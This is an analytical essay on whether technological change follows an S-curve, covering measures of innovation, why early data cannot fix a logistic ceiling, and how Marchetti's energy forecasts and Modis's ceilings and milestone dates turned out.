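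The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports a partial defence of Huebner's figures. A 2012 study by Woodley found that they correlate at 0.865 with those in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. The two sets evidently show the same overall pattern, though historians may share blind spots about recent work.

World population is also a questionable denominator, because much of its growth was in poor countries where few people had the chance to become inventors. In *Discussion of Huebner Article*, Modis (2005) made the related point that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of humanity. He agreed with Huebner that technological change can't speed up forever, but according to *A dark age of Innovation?* (Nova, 2005), he expected a long, slow decline instead of a plunge.

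Huebner had anticipated the problem with population and added a second measure, patents granted to US residents per head of the US population. This rate peaked in 1916 and then fell, with an upswing in the 1990s. By 2019, US residents were receiving about 167,000 patents a year, or roughly 500 per million people, compared with fewer than 400 at the earlier peak. Patents are a poor measure of technological progress, so the later rise and the earlier decline are equally weak evidence of changes in the pace of innovation.

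Huebner's figures might also have a cause other than an economic limit. A review of his paper, quoted in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), suggests that people lose interest in new technology as existing technology meets more of their needs. Huebner considered that the human brain might be the limit, since people now receive more information than they can process. In that case, he wrote, artificial intelligence or better ways of filtering information could raise the rate again.

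### Output per researcher

Huebner assumed that, without a limit, each person would become ever more productive at inventing, because there would be more technology to build on. Economists have questioned this assumption. Jones (2005) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that innovators have to learn more and more before they can add anything, so they train longer and specialise more narrowly. Each researcher may then achieve less even if the stock of possible discoveries is unlimited.

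Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the proportional growth rate of a technology or an economy by the number of researchers working on it, a number they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

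"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research effort in the US economy as a whole had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while output per researcher had fallen 41-fold. The growth rate, which is the product of the two, therefore fell by a little under half. A serious objection is that the paper's measure counts every doubling as the same amount of output. Going from one billion transistors to two billion counts the same as going from one thousand to two thousand, though it adds a million times as many. Researchers who added the same number of transistors every year would therefore appear less productive each year.

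Falling output per researcher doesn't imply a ceiling either. Bloom and colleagues use a model in which

y′/y = cR/y^β

where y is the level of technology, R the number of researchers, c a constant, and β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If R stays the same, y grows in proportion to t^(1/β), with t measured from a suitable starting date. With β = 1, technology advances by the same amount every year. With β = 2 it follows a square root, so each year adds less than the last, but it still passes every level eventually. In this model, a ceiling appears only if the number of researchers shrinks so fast that the total amount of future research is finite.

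The supply of researchers is a better reason to expect a slowdown than a fixed stock of discoveries. Research effort can't grow faster than population forever, and when research effort stops growing, the proportional growth rate will fall. How soon that happens depends on how many more people go into research and how much of the work machines can take over.

### Disruptive papers and economic productivity

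In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from −1 to 1 based on how later work cited them. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on, which suggests it replaced that work. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field.

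Critics led by Vincent Holst argued in 2024 that much of this decline comes from faulty records. A paper with no listed references gets the top score if anyone cites it, and such papers are more common in the older data, often because the database failed to record their references. Most of the decline disappeared when the critics removed these papers. Park and his co-authors replied that a decline remains after they account for the problem. Their original study found a decline only in the average, while the number of highly disruptive papers and patents each year stayed fairly stable. The average fell because researchers published many more papers of other kinds.

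Economic productivity can be used to gauge technological change without counting papers or inventions. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973. Growth then slowed for two decades, recovered to about 2.7 percent between 2000 and 2007, and fell to about 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. From 2023 to 2025 it was faster than in the 2010s. A single bell curve doesn't describe this record well. The figures also miss much of the value of free services and new kinds of products, and they rise and fall with investment and recessions as well as with technology.

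These percentages are proportional growth rates, which fall from the start of a logistic curve, so a decline in them doesn't show that the inflection point has passed. An hour of American work produced almost three times as much in the early 2010s as in 1960. A 1.5 percent increase therefore added more output per hour than a 2.8 percent increase had in 1960, and by this measure absolute growth was still rising.

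## Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

The reasons people give for a slowdown don't include a figure for the ceiling, so S-curve forecasters usually estimate it by fitting a curve to past growth. This works badly while growth is still far below the ceiling, because early measurements show how fast something is growing but hardly anything about what will eventually slow it. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the available data can determine a model's parameters.

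In the logistic equation, y′ = ky(1 − y/L), the ceiling L appears only in the damping term, (1 − y/L). At y = 2, this term is 0.98 for a ceiling of 100 and 0.998 for a ceiling of 1,000. If k is 0.1, proportional growth is 9.8 percent a year with the lower ceiling and 9.98 percent with the higher one, and at that stage the two ceilings can be distinguished only by this difference in growth rates.

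### Two ceilings, one early record

Suppose two logistic curves both start at 1 with k = 0.1, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year (rounded) | Exponential | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 100 | Gap between the two logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.10 | 2% |
| 23 | 10 | 9.91 | 9.17 | 8% |
| 35 | 31.6 | 30.7 | 24.2 | 27% |
| 46 | 100 | 91.0 | 50.3 | 81% |
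| 69 | 1,000 | 500 | 91.0 | 450% |

In year 23 the unchecked exponential stands at 10, and the logistic curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 stand at about 9.2 and 9.9. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of 10 percent, a typical reading would fall between 8.3 and 10.1 for the lower ceiling and between 8.9 and 10.9 for the higher one. Someone who had to pick one of the two ceilings from a single reading would be wrong about 35 percent of the time.

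With a reading every year from year 0 to year 23, the error rate falls to about 20 percent, but only if the forecaster already knows the starting value and k exactly. In practice the forecaster has to estimate both from the same data, and small changes in them hide the difference between the two curves. Lowering k from 0.100 to 0.097 and raising the starting value by 1 percent keeps the curve with the higher ceiling within about 2 percent of the other for all 23 years. The error rate is then about 44 percent, little better than guessing. Reducing it to 5 percent would take roughly 3,000 readings with independent errors over the same period, or one reading a year until year 46.

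The forum post *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* describes the task as telling apart two exponentials with very similar rates at the very beginning of their ranges. ("Sigmoid" means S-curve.) It adds that noise can't be the whole problem, because a logistic curve has three parameters and three exact readings determine them, however early they come. But the readings have to be extremely accurate. On the curve with a ceiling of 100, the values in years 0, 11.5 and 23 are 1, 3.10 and 9.17. The next table gives the ceiling a forecaster would calculate if only the last reading were wrong.

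| Error in the last reading | Calculated ceiling |
|---|---|
| −10% | 28 |
| −5% | 45 |
| −2% | 68 |
| none | 100 |
| +2% | 185 |
| +4.5% or more | no ceiling |

### Damping that leaves no early trace

These examples assume that the forecaster knows the curve is logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, showed that without this knowledge even perfect data may not be enough. They wrote the equation for a general S-curve as

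y′ = kH(y)y

where H is the damping function. It starts at 1 when y is close to zero and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In the logistic equation H is the straight line 1 − y/L, but there is no general reason why it should be.

One of their alternatives is

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

which means no damping at all up to half the ceiling, followed by a straight fall to zero. Growth is exactly exponential until y reaches L/2. Below that level every ceiling produces the same curve, so an infinite number of error-free measurements would not distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5.

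Even data that reach the inflection point may not determine the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues drew four curves that are identical up to an inflection point at 0.5, after which the damping strengthens at four rates they chose, giving ceilings of 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67. The rule that the ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point therefore depends on the curve being symmetrical, which data from the first half can't confirm. Modis uses this rule to estimate how much growth remains.

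This kind of hidden damping is plausible when a population contains different groups. The usual account of how a technology spreads divides its users into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. Early sales figures come entirely from the first two groups. If the others behave differently, those figures contain no information about when growth will slow or where it will stop. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in a population split into groups of 10 and 90 percent, with different immunity and incubation periods in each epidemic. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged strongly.

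A forecaster can always get a definite estimate of the ceiling by fitting a logistic curve to early data. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty" because the ceiling comes from the choice of formula.

### Why fitted ceilings tend to be too low

Estimates of the ceiling from early data tend to err in one direction, rather than being too high about as often as too low. Sandberg and colleagues took a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate (k) of 1 and its inflection point at time 0, and sampled it at times −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1. They added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is large compared with the first few values, since the curve is still below 0.02 at time −4. They then estimated the ceiling, and repeated the process 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the correct one.

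The experiment probably understates the difficulty of locating the ceiling. It began by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely. The true ceiling was 1, the middle of that range, so data containing no information would also have given an average estimate of 1. Knowing the growth rate also did little to improve any single estimate. The reported standard deviations are 0.14 without the growth rate and 0.19 with it. If these describe the spread across the 500 trials, the typical error was just under 0.2 either way.

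They identify two biases in forecasts made before the inflection point. The estimated inflection date tends to be close to the present, and the estimated ceiling tends toward twice the current level. On a logistic curve these amount to the same mistake, since the inflection point is at half the ceiling. When they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates, the estimated inflection date kept moving later until the actual inflection, around day 20. They connect this pattern to repeated forecasts of an imminent peak in oil production and in Covid-19 cases.

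With no other information, twice the current level is a defensible guess for the ceiling. If the chance that the ceiling is more than m times today's level is 1/m, the median ceiling is twice today's level. But this guess puts today's level at the halfway point, which Sandberg and colleagues point out is the least likely place to be, because an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top. A logistic curve takes less than a fifth as long to go from 40 to 60 percent of its ceiling as from 10 to 90 percent. They advise treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping is strong at the start and weakens later, in which case the estimate is more likely to be an upper bound.

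Wagenvoort (2026), in an Oxford doctoral thesis titled *A brief exploration of S-curves*, measured the bias in much larger simulations. He generated 10,000 growth records for each stage of a logistic curve, each with 50 data points and noise of about 10 percent. He fitted them with the Fisher–Pry transformation, choosing the ceiling that brought the points closest to a straight line. When the records stopped at 5 percent of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was only 0.4 times the true value, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55 times. The median estimate of the time to the inflection point was 7 years, when the correct figure was 10. The estimated growth rate was close to correct throughout.

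The bias shrank as the records got longer, but it could persist until growth reached 30 to 40 percent of the ceiling. A technology can therefore reach a quarter of its final size while the usual fit still underestimates the ceiling.

The size of the bias depends on the fitting method, though changing the method doesn't remove the uncertainty. When Wagenvoort fitted the raw figures by least squares, the median estimate at 5 percent was about 0.7 times the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the ceiling. A few enormous estimates pulled the average far above the true value. When he made the noise proportional to the current level and fitted the logarithms of the data, he found almost no bias unless the noise was well above 10 percent. Early in a curve, this noise is nearly the same as the noise in his main simulation, so the figure of 0.4 is probably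 due in large part to the Fisher–Pry fit.

### Correcting the bias

Wagenvoort proposes a correction that uses simulated data, a technique known as a parametric bootstrap. It takes advantage of the fact that early data give fairly good estimates of the growth rate and the noise:

1. He fits a curve to the real data and keeps the estimated growth rate and noise level.
2. He simulates many records with that growth rate and noise and a ceiling of his own choosing, and cuts them off at various stages.
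3. He fits each simulated record and calculates the factor by which the average estimate misses the known ceiling at each stage.
4. He finds the stage that best matches the real data, judging by the estimated time to the inflection point, and divides the original estimate by the factor for that stage.

For records that stop at 5 percent of the ceiling, this correction brings the median estimate almost exactly to the true value, but it widens the spread. The middle half of the estimates then runs from 0.6 to 1.25 times the true ceiling. The correction also requires the right model of the noise. When he doubled the noise to about 20 percent, the corrected median for records ending between 1 and 5 percent of the ceiling was still only 0.3 to 0.8 times the true value.

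Real data are often noisier than the data in Wagenvoort's main simulation, which used a noise level of 0.1. When he applied the correction to solar power and electric cars, he estimated noise levels between 0.36 and 0.52 on the same scale. The records for electric cars had only 15 data points. He presents the resulting forecasts as demonstrations of the method, which seems right.

Modis had warned of this bias long before, in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007). After 22 years and, by his count, between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic fits, he wrote that a fitted curve will flatten "as early and as low as it is allowed" by the constraints of the procedure, whatever program one uses. To compensate, he usually makes several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, which is most often the one that gives recent data the most weight.

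Modis's compensation moves the estimate in a sensible direction, but he leaves its size to the forecaster's judgment, "within reason". Even with this compensation, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later.

### The Debecker–Modis error tables

Modis called the Nobel result bad luck and noted that it was within the expected error. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis and Alain Debecker, 1994) provides the estimates of that error. Modis and Debecker fitted some 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data and tabulated the uncertainty in all three parameters. A forecaster who knows the error in the data points and how much of the curve they cover can find the likely error in the ceiling from these tables.

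Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the ceiling will be accurate to within 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. In 2007 Modis gave a confidence level of 95 percent for what appears to be the same case. Both levels are well above the 68 percent that, Modis complains, forecasters usually mean when they quote an error of 10 percent without stating a confidence level.

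The tables are hard to use before the inflection point because a forecaster needs to know the ceiling to know how much of the curve the data cover. Suppose growth has reached 20 percent of its true ceiling, but the fit puts the ceiling at twice the current level. The forecaster will think the data cover half the curve and expect an error of at most 20 percent, but the true ceiling is 2.5 times the estimate.

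The simulated data came from logistic curves, so the tables do not account for the risk that the real process follows some other curve. Using them also requires an estimate of the error in each data point, which Modis admits forecasters can usually only guess. When he updated a curve for American AIDS cases after ten years, he found that the old figures had been revised by up to 80 percent.

### A close fit is not enough

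The data may not show forecasters which S-curve to use. Tsai and colleagues note that there are many, including flexible ones that can be either symmetrical or asymmetrical. In *Technological Forecasting* (1998), Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam examined 29 S-curve models, sorting them into three classes by when the inflection point occurs. They simulated data from known models and tested whether a forecaster could identify the right model from the data. Identifying a class of plausible models was easier than identifying the best model. They concluded, in a passage that Sandberg and colleagues quote, that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification".

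A curve can fit early data closely and still have the wrong ceiling. The three exact readings used earlier, 1, 3.10 and 9.17, lie on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100. A Gompertz curve with a ceiling of about 6 trillion can pass through the same points, and the two curves differ by less than half a percent anywhere between those points. A forecaster working with ordinary data could not tell from the first 23 years which curve was right. Later data would separate them, because by year 46 the logistic curve reaches 50 and the Gompertz curve 71.

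Meade and Islam suggested combining the forecasts of several plausible models. The combined forecasts tended to do better than the individual ones. Combining protects against picking one very bad curve, but models fitted to the same early data may share a bias.

Modis says a forecaster should have good reasons for using an S-curve, ideally that it describes a well-defined "species" that can multiply and that competes for a limited resource. But he also accepts a good fit alone as sufficient if the data cover a large section of the curve. That is reasonable when the data extend well past the inflection point. Before then, the forecaster can't know how much of the curve they cover.

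Forecasters also have to decide what to count. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue. The forecasts were very different, because cumulative revenue levels off only as yearly revenue falls to zero. He preferred the cumulative version, and in 2007 he thought Microsoft might have earned half the revenue it ever would. Its yearly revenue has since more than tripled after inflation.

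Completed S-curves offer better evidence about the usual shape. Wagenvoort and three co-authors searched 1,362 historical series and kept 120 technologies that had nearly finished growing, from canals to mobile phones. They compared several curves and settled on one known as the Bertalanffy–Richards curve:

y′ = ky(1 − (y/L)^β)

This curve is logistic when β = 1 and approaches the Gompertz curve as β approaches zero, with k rescaled to match. The best overall value of β was about 2/3. With each technology rescaled to the same ceiling, growth rate and midpoint, this single curve accounted for 93 percent of the variation.

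At β = 2/3 the curve is slightly asymmetric. The inflection point comes at 46 percent of the ceiling, and growth from 50 to 90 percent takes about 14 percent longer than growth from 10 to 50 percent. If these technologies are a fair guide, a forecaster who doubles the level at the inflection point will underestimate the ceiling by only about 7 percent. This partly supports the S-curve school, but the sample included only completed S-curves, so every technology in it was certain to level off. The finding also concerns single technologies, whereas Modis applies the curve to all change at once.

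### What makes a ceiling easier to estimate

Knowing the ceiling independently helps most. In the example with 10 percent noise, 24 yearly readings barely distinguished a ceiling of 100 from one of 1,000. But a forecaster who knows that the ceiling is 100 and the curve is logistic can use the same readings to place the inflection point in year 46, within about two years, more than two decades in advance. Forecasts of market shares have this advantage.

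Some forecasters use a rule of thumb that predictions become reliable once growth passes a third of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues trace the rule to a paper on Covid-19 whose estimates of the ceilings were far too low. They trust the rule only when the ceiling comes from independent evidence.

A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can still show how much the forecast depends on it. Wagenvoort and his co-authors estimate from past growth and the general pattern of the 120 technologies that solar power has reached between 0.3 and 14 percent of its eventual level, so its ceiling could be anywhere from 7 to 330 times the current level. They then fixed the ceiling at different values and calculated how likely solar power was to meet the targets in the International Energy Agency's net-zero emissions scenario, which includes 24.2 terawatts of solar capacity in 2050. Solar would beat those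 targets if its ceiling is above 25 terawatts and would probably miss them if the ceiling is lower. Readers can apply this result to their own estimates of the ceiling, based on their views about land, materials or electricity demand.

A known mechanism can narrow the range too. In the simplest model of an epidemic, infections slow when each patient meets too few people who are still susceptible. If each early patient infects R people, this happens once a fraction 1 − 1/R of the population has had the disease. An R of 2 gives 50 percent and an R of 4 gives 75 percent, so even a rough estimate of R narrows the range. The model assumes that everyone mixes at random, and early estimates of R for a new disease are poor. Still, the model ties the ceiling to something researchers can measure by other means, such as tracing contacts. Choosing the logistic equation doesn't by itself provide this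 kind of knowledge.

Data from after the inflection point help locate the ceiling because they show the damping directly. Sandberg and colleagues cite an analysis of an S-curve model in which early data were sensitive to the growth rate and almost insensitive to the ceiling, while the reverse was true after the inflection point. Noise can make the inflection point hard to recognise for some time after it has passed. Where a second S-curve follows, as in England's population, the ceiling of the first is a poor guide to the total.

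Forecasters can check their methods by hiding the later part of a record, fitting the earlier part and comparing the forecast with what happened. Wagenvoort and his co-authors did this for their 120 technologies. Among the 68 with enough early data to start at 5 percent of the final level, the median forecast was typically within a factor of two of the actual value, sometimes many decades ahead. That is good for technologies that still had a twentyfold rise to come. The logistic version had larger errors at every range. The test was easier than real forecasting, however, because the team used the whole collection to set the plausible range of growth rates and knew that every technology in it had completed an S-curve.

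Modis can't compare many cases of growing complexity, because there is only one human history. He could still refit his curve using only the milestones known at earlier dates, to see whether the estimated peak stays at the same date or moves later as newer milestones are added.

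## How the forecasts of Marchetti and Modis turned out

Marchetti and Modis attached dates to many of their forecasts, and enough of those dates have passed to check the S-curve method against events. Marchetti's energy forecasts are the oldest, and they are the easiest to score because countries have kept records of fuel use throughout.

### Coal, oil and gas since the 1970s

In 1977 Marchetti extended his lines for the world's fuels into the twenty-first century. Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, added three decades of newer data to his chart and found "an astonishing deviation" from the forecast. They aren't opponents of the method, since Tessaleno Devezas works with logistic curves and LePoire expects an envelope of S-curves to level off.

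The table gives percentages of world primary energy. The fossil-fuel figures for 2000 come from Devezas and colleagues, and the nuclear forecast comes from Marchetti and Nakicenovic. The figures for the mid-1970s and mid-2020s are rounded from standard energy statistics. The forecast for 2025 is a new calculation that starts from the forecast for 2000, with solar or fusion energy at 1 percent in 2000. It assumes that every source keeps the pace of past substitutions, which took a century to go from 1 to 50 percent, and that gas supplies the remainder.

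| Source | Mid-1970s | 2000, forecast | 2000, actual | 2025, implied forecast | Mid-2020s, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 27 | 10 | 25 | 3 | 27 |
| Oil | 46 | 25 | 37 | 10 | 32 |
| Natural gas | 18 | 52 | 25 | 67 | 24 |
| Nuclear | 1 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 4 |
| Solar or fusion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

(The columns don't add up to 100, partly because the actual figures include hydropower and the forecasts left it out.)

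Marchetti was right that oil would lose share and gas would gain it, but both changes were much smaller than he expected, and coal's share hardly declined. A forecast of no change from the mid-1970s would have been more accurate. For coal, oil, gas and nuclear power in 2000, its errors add up to 23 percentage points and Marchetti's to 54. For the mid-2020s, the totals are 23 and about 100.

The forecast for gas has the largest error because the model calculates its share as whatever remains after the other fuels. In 2000, coal's share was 15 percentage points higher than forecast and oil's was 12 points higher, so the share of gas was 27 points lower.

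This result weakens the best evidence for the model. In Marchetti and Nakicenovic's test on data from 1900 to 1920, the largest error after fifty years was about 7 points. The 1977 forecast, made without knowing the outcome, was off by up to 27 points in less than half that time.

Coal's share of world energy rose after 2000 as China industrialised, reaching about 30 percent around 2011, although in the model a source's share never recovers once it has started to decline. In 2024 the world burned more coal than in any earlier year.

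Marchetti and Nakicenovic forecast nuclear power well. The record was too short to fit a curve, so they had to use their judgment. The International Atomic Energy Agency's list of planned reactors implied at least 430 gigawatts of capacity by 1990, or 5 to 10 percent of world energy. Marchetti and Nakicenovic allowed for delays and assumed a 6 percent share in 2000. Capacity in 1990 was only about 320 gigawatts, and the share in 2000 was almost exactly 6 percent. They also expected West Germany to produce nuclear energy equal to 50 million tonnes of coal in 1985, when official plans implied 90 million. The actual figure was a little under 50 million.

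But their model doesn't allow a young technology to stall at 6 percent of the market. Nuclear power's share has fallen since 2000, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic also predicted in 1979 that solar and fusion energy would play a negligible part for fifty years, which held for about four decades. Solar power reached 1 percent of world energy only in the late 2010s, then took about seven years to reach 3 percent, counting the fuel it displaces. At the pace of past substitutions, going from 1 to 3 percent takes 24 years. The match in the last row of the table is therefore a coincidence, due to a late start and very fast growth. They had warned that a new source often grows quickly at first and slows at 2 or 3 percent, and solar power is only now reaching the range where that warning can be tested.

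Marchetti also overestimated total energy use. In 1984 he assumed that it would grow by 3 percent a year from 1975, but it has grown by about 2 percent. By the mid-2020s his total was some 60 percent too high. If he had assumed 2.3 percent, the growth rate of the preceding century, the error would have been less than 20 percent. According to Vaclav Smil, a Canadian energy scholar whom Devezas and colleagues cite, many well-known forecasts of American energy use in 2000, published between 1960 and 1979, were also at least 40 to 50 percent too high.

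### Smil's criticism

Smil objected to Marchetti's view of the energy system as well as to his numbers. In a passage that Devezas and colleagues quote, he wrote that after 1973 the world moved from energy substitution to "largely stable energy shares". The causes he suggested included the revival of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the collapse of the Soviet Union and a surprisingly efficient China. Marchetti and Nakicenovic thought the system would absorb such events without leaving its trend. Smil concluded that Marchetti was wrong to believe that nothing could influence the system.

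The growth of nuclear power in France supports Smil's argument. Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected nuclear power to grow slightly more slowly in France than in West Germany. They calculated that the reactors France was building would supply about 14 percent of its primary energy in 1981, and noted that growth would be much slower if nuclear power kept to the historical pace. France finished the reactors more or less on schedule. By 1990 nuclear power supplied about three quarters of French electricity and about a third of West Germany's. The two countries had similar economies and access to the same technology, so government policy is the obvious explanation for the difference.

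In *Technology substitution in the energy market*, Terneus Escudero, Coppola and Marschoff (1997) compared the logistic model with energy use in different countries and found that there too, the data had scattered more widely around the model in recent decades. They got better results by treating substitution as a competition between electricity and all other energy delivered to users. With only two competitors, nobody has to decide which source is saturating and should be assigned the rest of the market. But this version can't forecast the use of any particular fuel, because electricity can come from coal as well as sunlight.

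### Energy efficiency as a missing competitor

Devezas and colleagues accepted that Marchetti's forecast had failed, but they thought logistic substitution was still going on and that he had picked the wrong competitors.

They first treated oil and gas as a single source, because the two fuels come from similar deposits, often through the same companies, and their shares had moved together. Combining them reduces the error but does not remove it. Marchetti's forecasts for the two fuels in 2000 add up to 77 percent, while their actual combined share was about 62 percent.

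Devezas and colleagues then added energy efficiency as a competitor, counting the energy saved as if it were a fuel. The world economy produced about 45 percent more per unit of energy in 2000 than in 1970. If fossil fuels supply 45 percent of energy and output per unit of energy has risen by half since a chosen starting year, their adjusted share is 45 divided by 1.5, or 30 percent, and the other 15 points go to efficiency. On this accounting, fossil fuels lost share to efficiency after the 1970s.

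Saving energy competes with supplying it, as when a household buys better windows instead of more gas. But the adjustment makes fossil fuels appear to decline whenever the economy needs less energy per dollar, even if their actual shares stay the same. The size of the decline also depends on the starting year, which was 1960 for the world. Devezas and colleagues fitted their logistic curves partly to official American projections for the years up to 2020. Those projections assumed nearly constant fuel shares and a 2 percent annual gain in efficiency, so the curves continue smoothly partly because of these assumptions.

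The new version also included forecasts that can be checked. Extrapolating the unadjusted shares with a statistical model, Devezas and colleagues forecast that nuclear and renewable energy combined would reach 30 percent in 2034. The share is now nearly 20 percent, so this forecast could still come close. With the efficiency adjustment, they expected 30 percent in 2014. The unadjusted share that year was about 14 percent. The adjusted share would have been 30 percent only if output per unit of energy had risen 2.6-fold since 1960, and it had risen less than twofold.

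The creators of the substitution model gave less of an answer, and their later writings described here don't explain why gas didn't replace coal and oil as forecast. Nakicenovic later called competition between energy sources a regular process that simple rules could describe, beside a chart whose data ended in the early 1990s. Devezas and colleagues were surprised that IIASA's newer forecasts didn't discuss the deviation. Those forecasts did become less definite. In 1995 Nakicenovic and a co-author published six scenarios for world energy, including both a return to coal and a rapid move away from fossil fuels. Marchetti, looking back after about thirty years, wrote that his approach had "worked beyond my expectations" in many social and economic fields.

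### Modis's ceilings

Modis revisited his old forecasts in sequels to his 1992 book *Predictions*, written about ten and twenty years later, and he reported the failure of his Nobel forecast himself. He made several more forecasts in his 2012 case against the singularity. The forecasts in the table are his, but the outcomes and benchmarks are new estimates based on public statistics.

| Quantity | Modis's forecast | Outcome | Simple benchmark |
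|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users, United States | ceiling of 72% of the population, already reached | over 90% | no change: 72% |
| Internet users, European Union | little more than 67% | over 90% | no change: 67% |
| Internet users, rest of the world | from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years | 45% to 60% | recent trend: roughly 40% |
| Transistors per processor | at most 8 times the level of about 2012 | about 30 times by 2023 | doubling every two years: 45 times |
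| Total US oil production since 1859 | ceiling of about 215 billion barrels | about 250 billion by 2024 | constant yearly output from 2010: 228 billion |

All five ceilings were too low, as ceilings fitted to early data tend to be. None of the forecasts did better than its benchmark, though the forecast for Internet users in America and Europe was almost the same as its benchmark.

The range for Internet users elsewhere depends on whether the ten years start with Modis's data or with publication. Modis said that 33 percent could not be the final level, since use in Africa, China and India would eventually grow by a large factor. He thought the necessary infrastructure would take some time, but cheap smartphones and mobile networks arrived sooner than he expected.

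The transistor comparison uses an Intel processor from 2012 with 3.1 billion transistors and an Apple processor from 2023 with 92 billion. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the Apple chip also does graphics and other work. Still, the S-curve's ceiling was too low by a factor of almost four, while the old rule of doubling every two years gave a figure about 50 percent too high. Kurzweil also expected this kind of progress to end by 2019. The oil ceiling is inferred from Modis's statement that production had reached about 20 percent of it in 1951. It proved too low because companies learned to extract oil from shale.

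Modis also forecast that growth in American gross domestic product (GDP) would slow progressively from 2013. Measured in 2017 dollars, the economy grew by about 2.9 trillion dollars in the decade before 2013 and by about 4.9 trillion in the decade after. These figures show no sign of the slowdown, but they don't rule out his curve, because the first decade included a severe recession and a logistic curve is nearly straight around its midpoint. The recession came near the end of his data and probably made growth look closer to its limit than it was.

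World population is going better for him. Modis expects 9.0 billion people in 2040, and the UN projects only slightly more.

### The milestone after the Internet

Modis's forecasts of historical milestones are harder to score, and he has changed the dates. In 2002 he wrote that his logistic curve put the next three milestones around 2038, 2083 and 2152. The exponential curve he rejected put them around 2013, 2020 and 2023, and all later ones before 2026.

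Modis was counting from 2000, but his later papers count from the Internet in 1995, as his definition requires. In a January 2020 update, he put the next milestone in 2033 on the logistic curve, and milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 on the exponential. Two years later, he put the logistic milestones in 2033, 2078 and 2146, and the exponential ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021.

The correction was right, but it made the exponential forecast look worse. The forecast implied one new milestone by the end of 2018 under the 2002 dates and three under the corrected dates. Modis said that none had appeared and took this as confirmation that a singularity was not coming. In 2022 he still held that nothing since 1995 compared with the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

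Three years later, Modis counted AI as a milestone of comparable importance and dated it to 2023. He acknowledges that it came ten years earlier than he had forecast, but he had named the right technology. In 2022 he suggested that AI would be part of the milestone expected in 2033.

If one accepts Modis's date for AI, the gap after the Internet was 28 years. The logistic forecast was 38 years and the exponential forecast was 13, while repeating the previous gap would have given 45. The logistic forecast was therefore the closest of the three, which is a success for Modis. But if AI arrived before about 2018, the exponential forecast was closer, judging by the ratio of the predicted gap to the actual one.

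Modis was also right to reject the exponential as a long-run forecast. In 2012 Modis pointed out that it implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. That year has passed, and nobody has proposed that many milestones for it. But the exponential forecast was so extreme that almost any alternative would have been more accurate.

The bigger problem is that Modis decides what counts as a milestone without having set a rule in advance. He now groups AI with big data and social media, both of which were already widespread when he wrote in 2020 that no milestone had appeared. In 2022 he suggested that the 2033 milestone would combine AI with robotics, nanotechnology, bioengineering and a human mission to Mars. After he moved AI to 2023, nanotechnology and bioengineering became candidates for the next milestone, around 2050, along with neuroscience and quantum computing.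 The list is so broad that something on it will probably qualify near any date he chooses.

### A peak that moves with the calendar

In 2002 Modis placed the peak in the rate of change around 1990. In a newer fit he places it around 2015, between the Internet and AI, or in 2016 when he uses all 128 of his dates instead of only the major ones. His estimate moved about 25 years later between papers published 23 years apart, as one would expect if the method tends to place the inflection point near the present.

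Modis sees the two results as largely compatible, because the Internet was at the peak of the old curve and is slightly before the peak of the new one. But he changed the list of milestones between the studies, which could account for the later peak.

Using a single list for both dates removes this problem. The list that Modis published in 2026 has 14 milestones and ends with AI. Leaving AI out gives the record as it would have looked to a forecaster before 2023, with 13 milestones and 12 gaps. The fits below are new calculations using ordinary least squares, which gives every point equal weight.

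| Curve | Fitted to | Estimated peak | Next milestone after the Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | complexity scores | 1926 | 2093 |
| Exponential | complexity scores | none | 2020 |
| Logistic | logarithms of gaps | 1956 | 2044 |
| Exponential | logarithms of gaps | none | 2004 |
| No change in the gap | | | 2041 |

Modis now fits his curve to the complexity scores. Before AI was added as a milestone, this method would have put the peak of change in the 1920s and the next milestone seventy years too late. The last two gaps between milestones were then both 46 years long, so the best symmetrical curve peaked almost exactly halfway between them. Adding AI moved the peak by almost ninety years.

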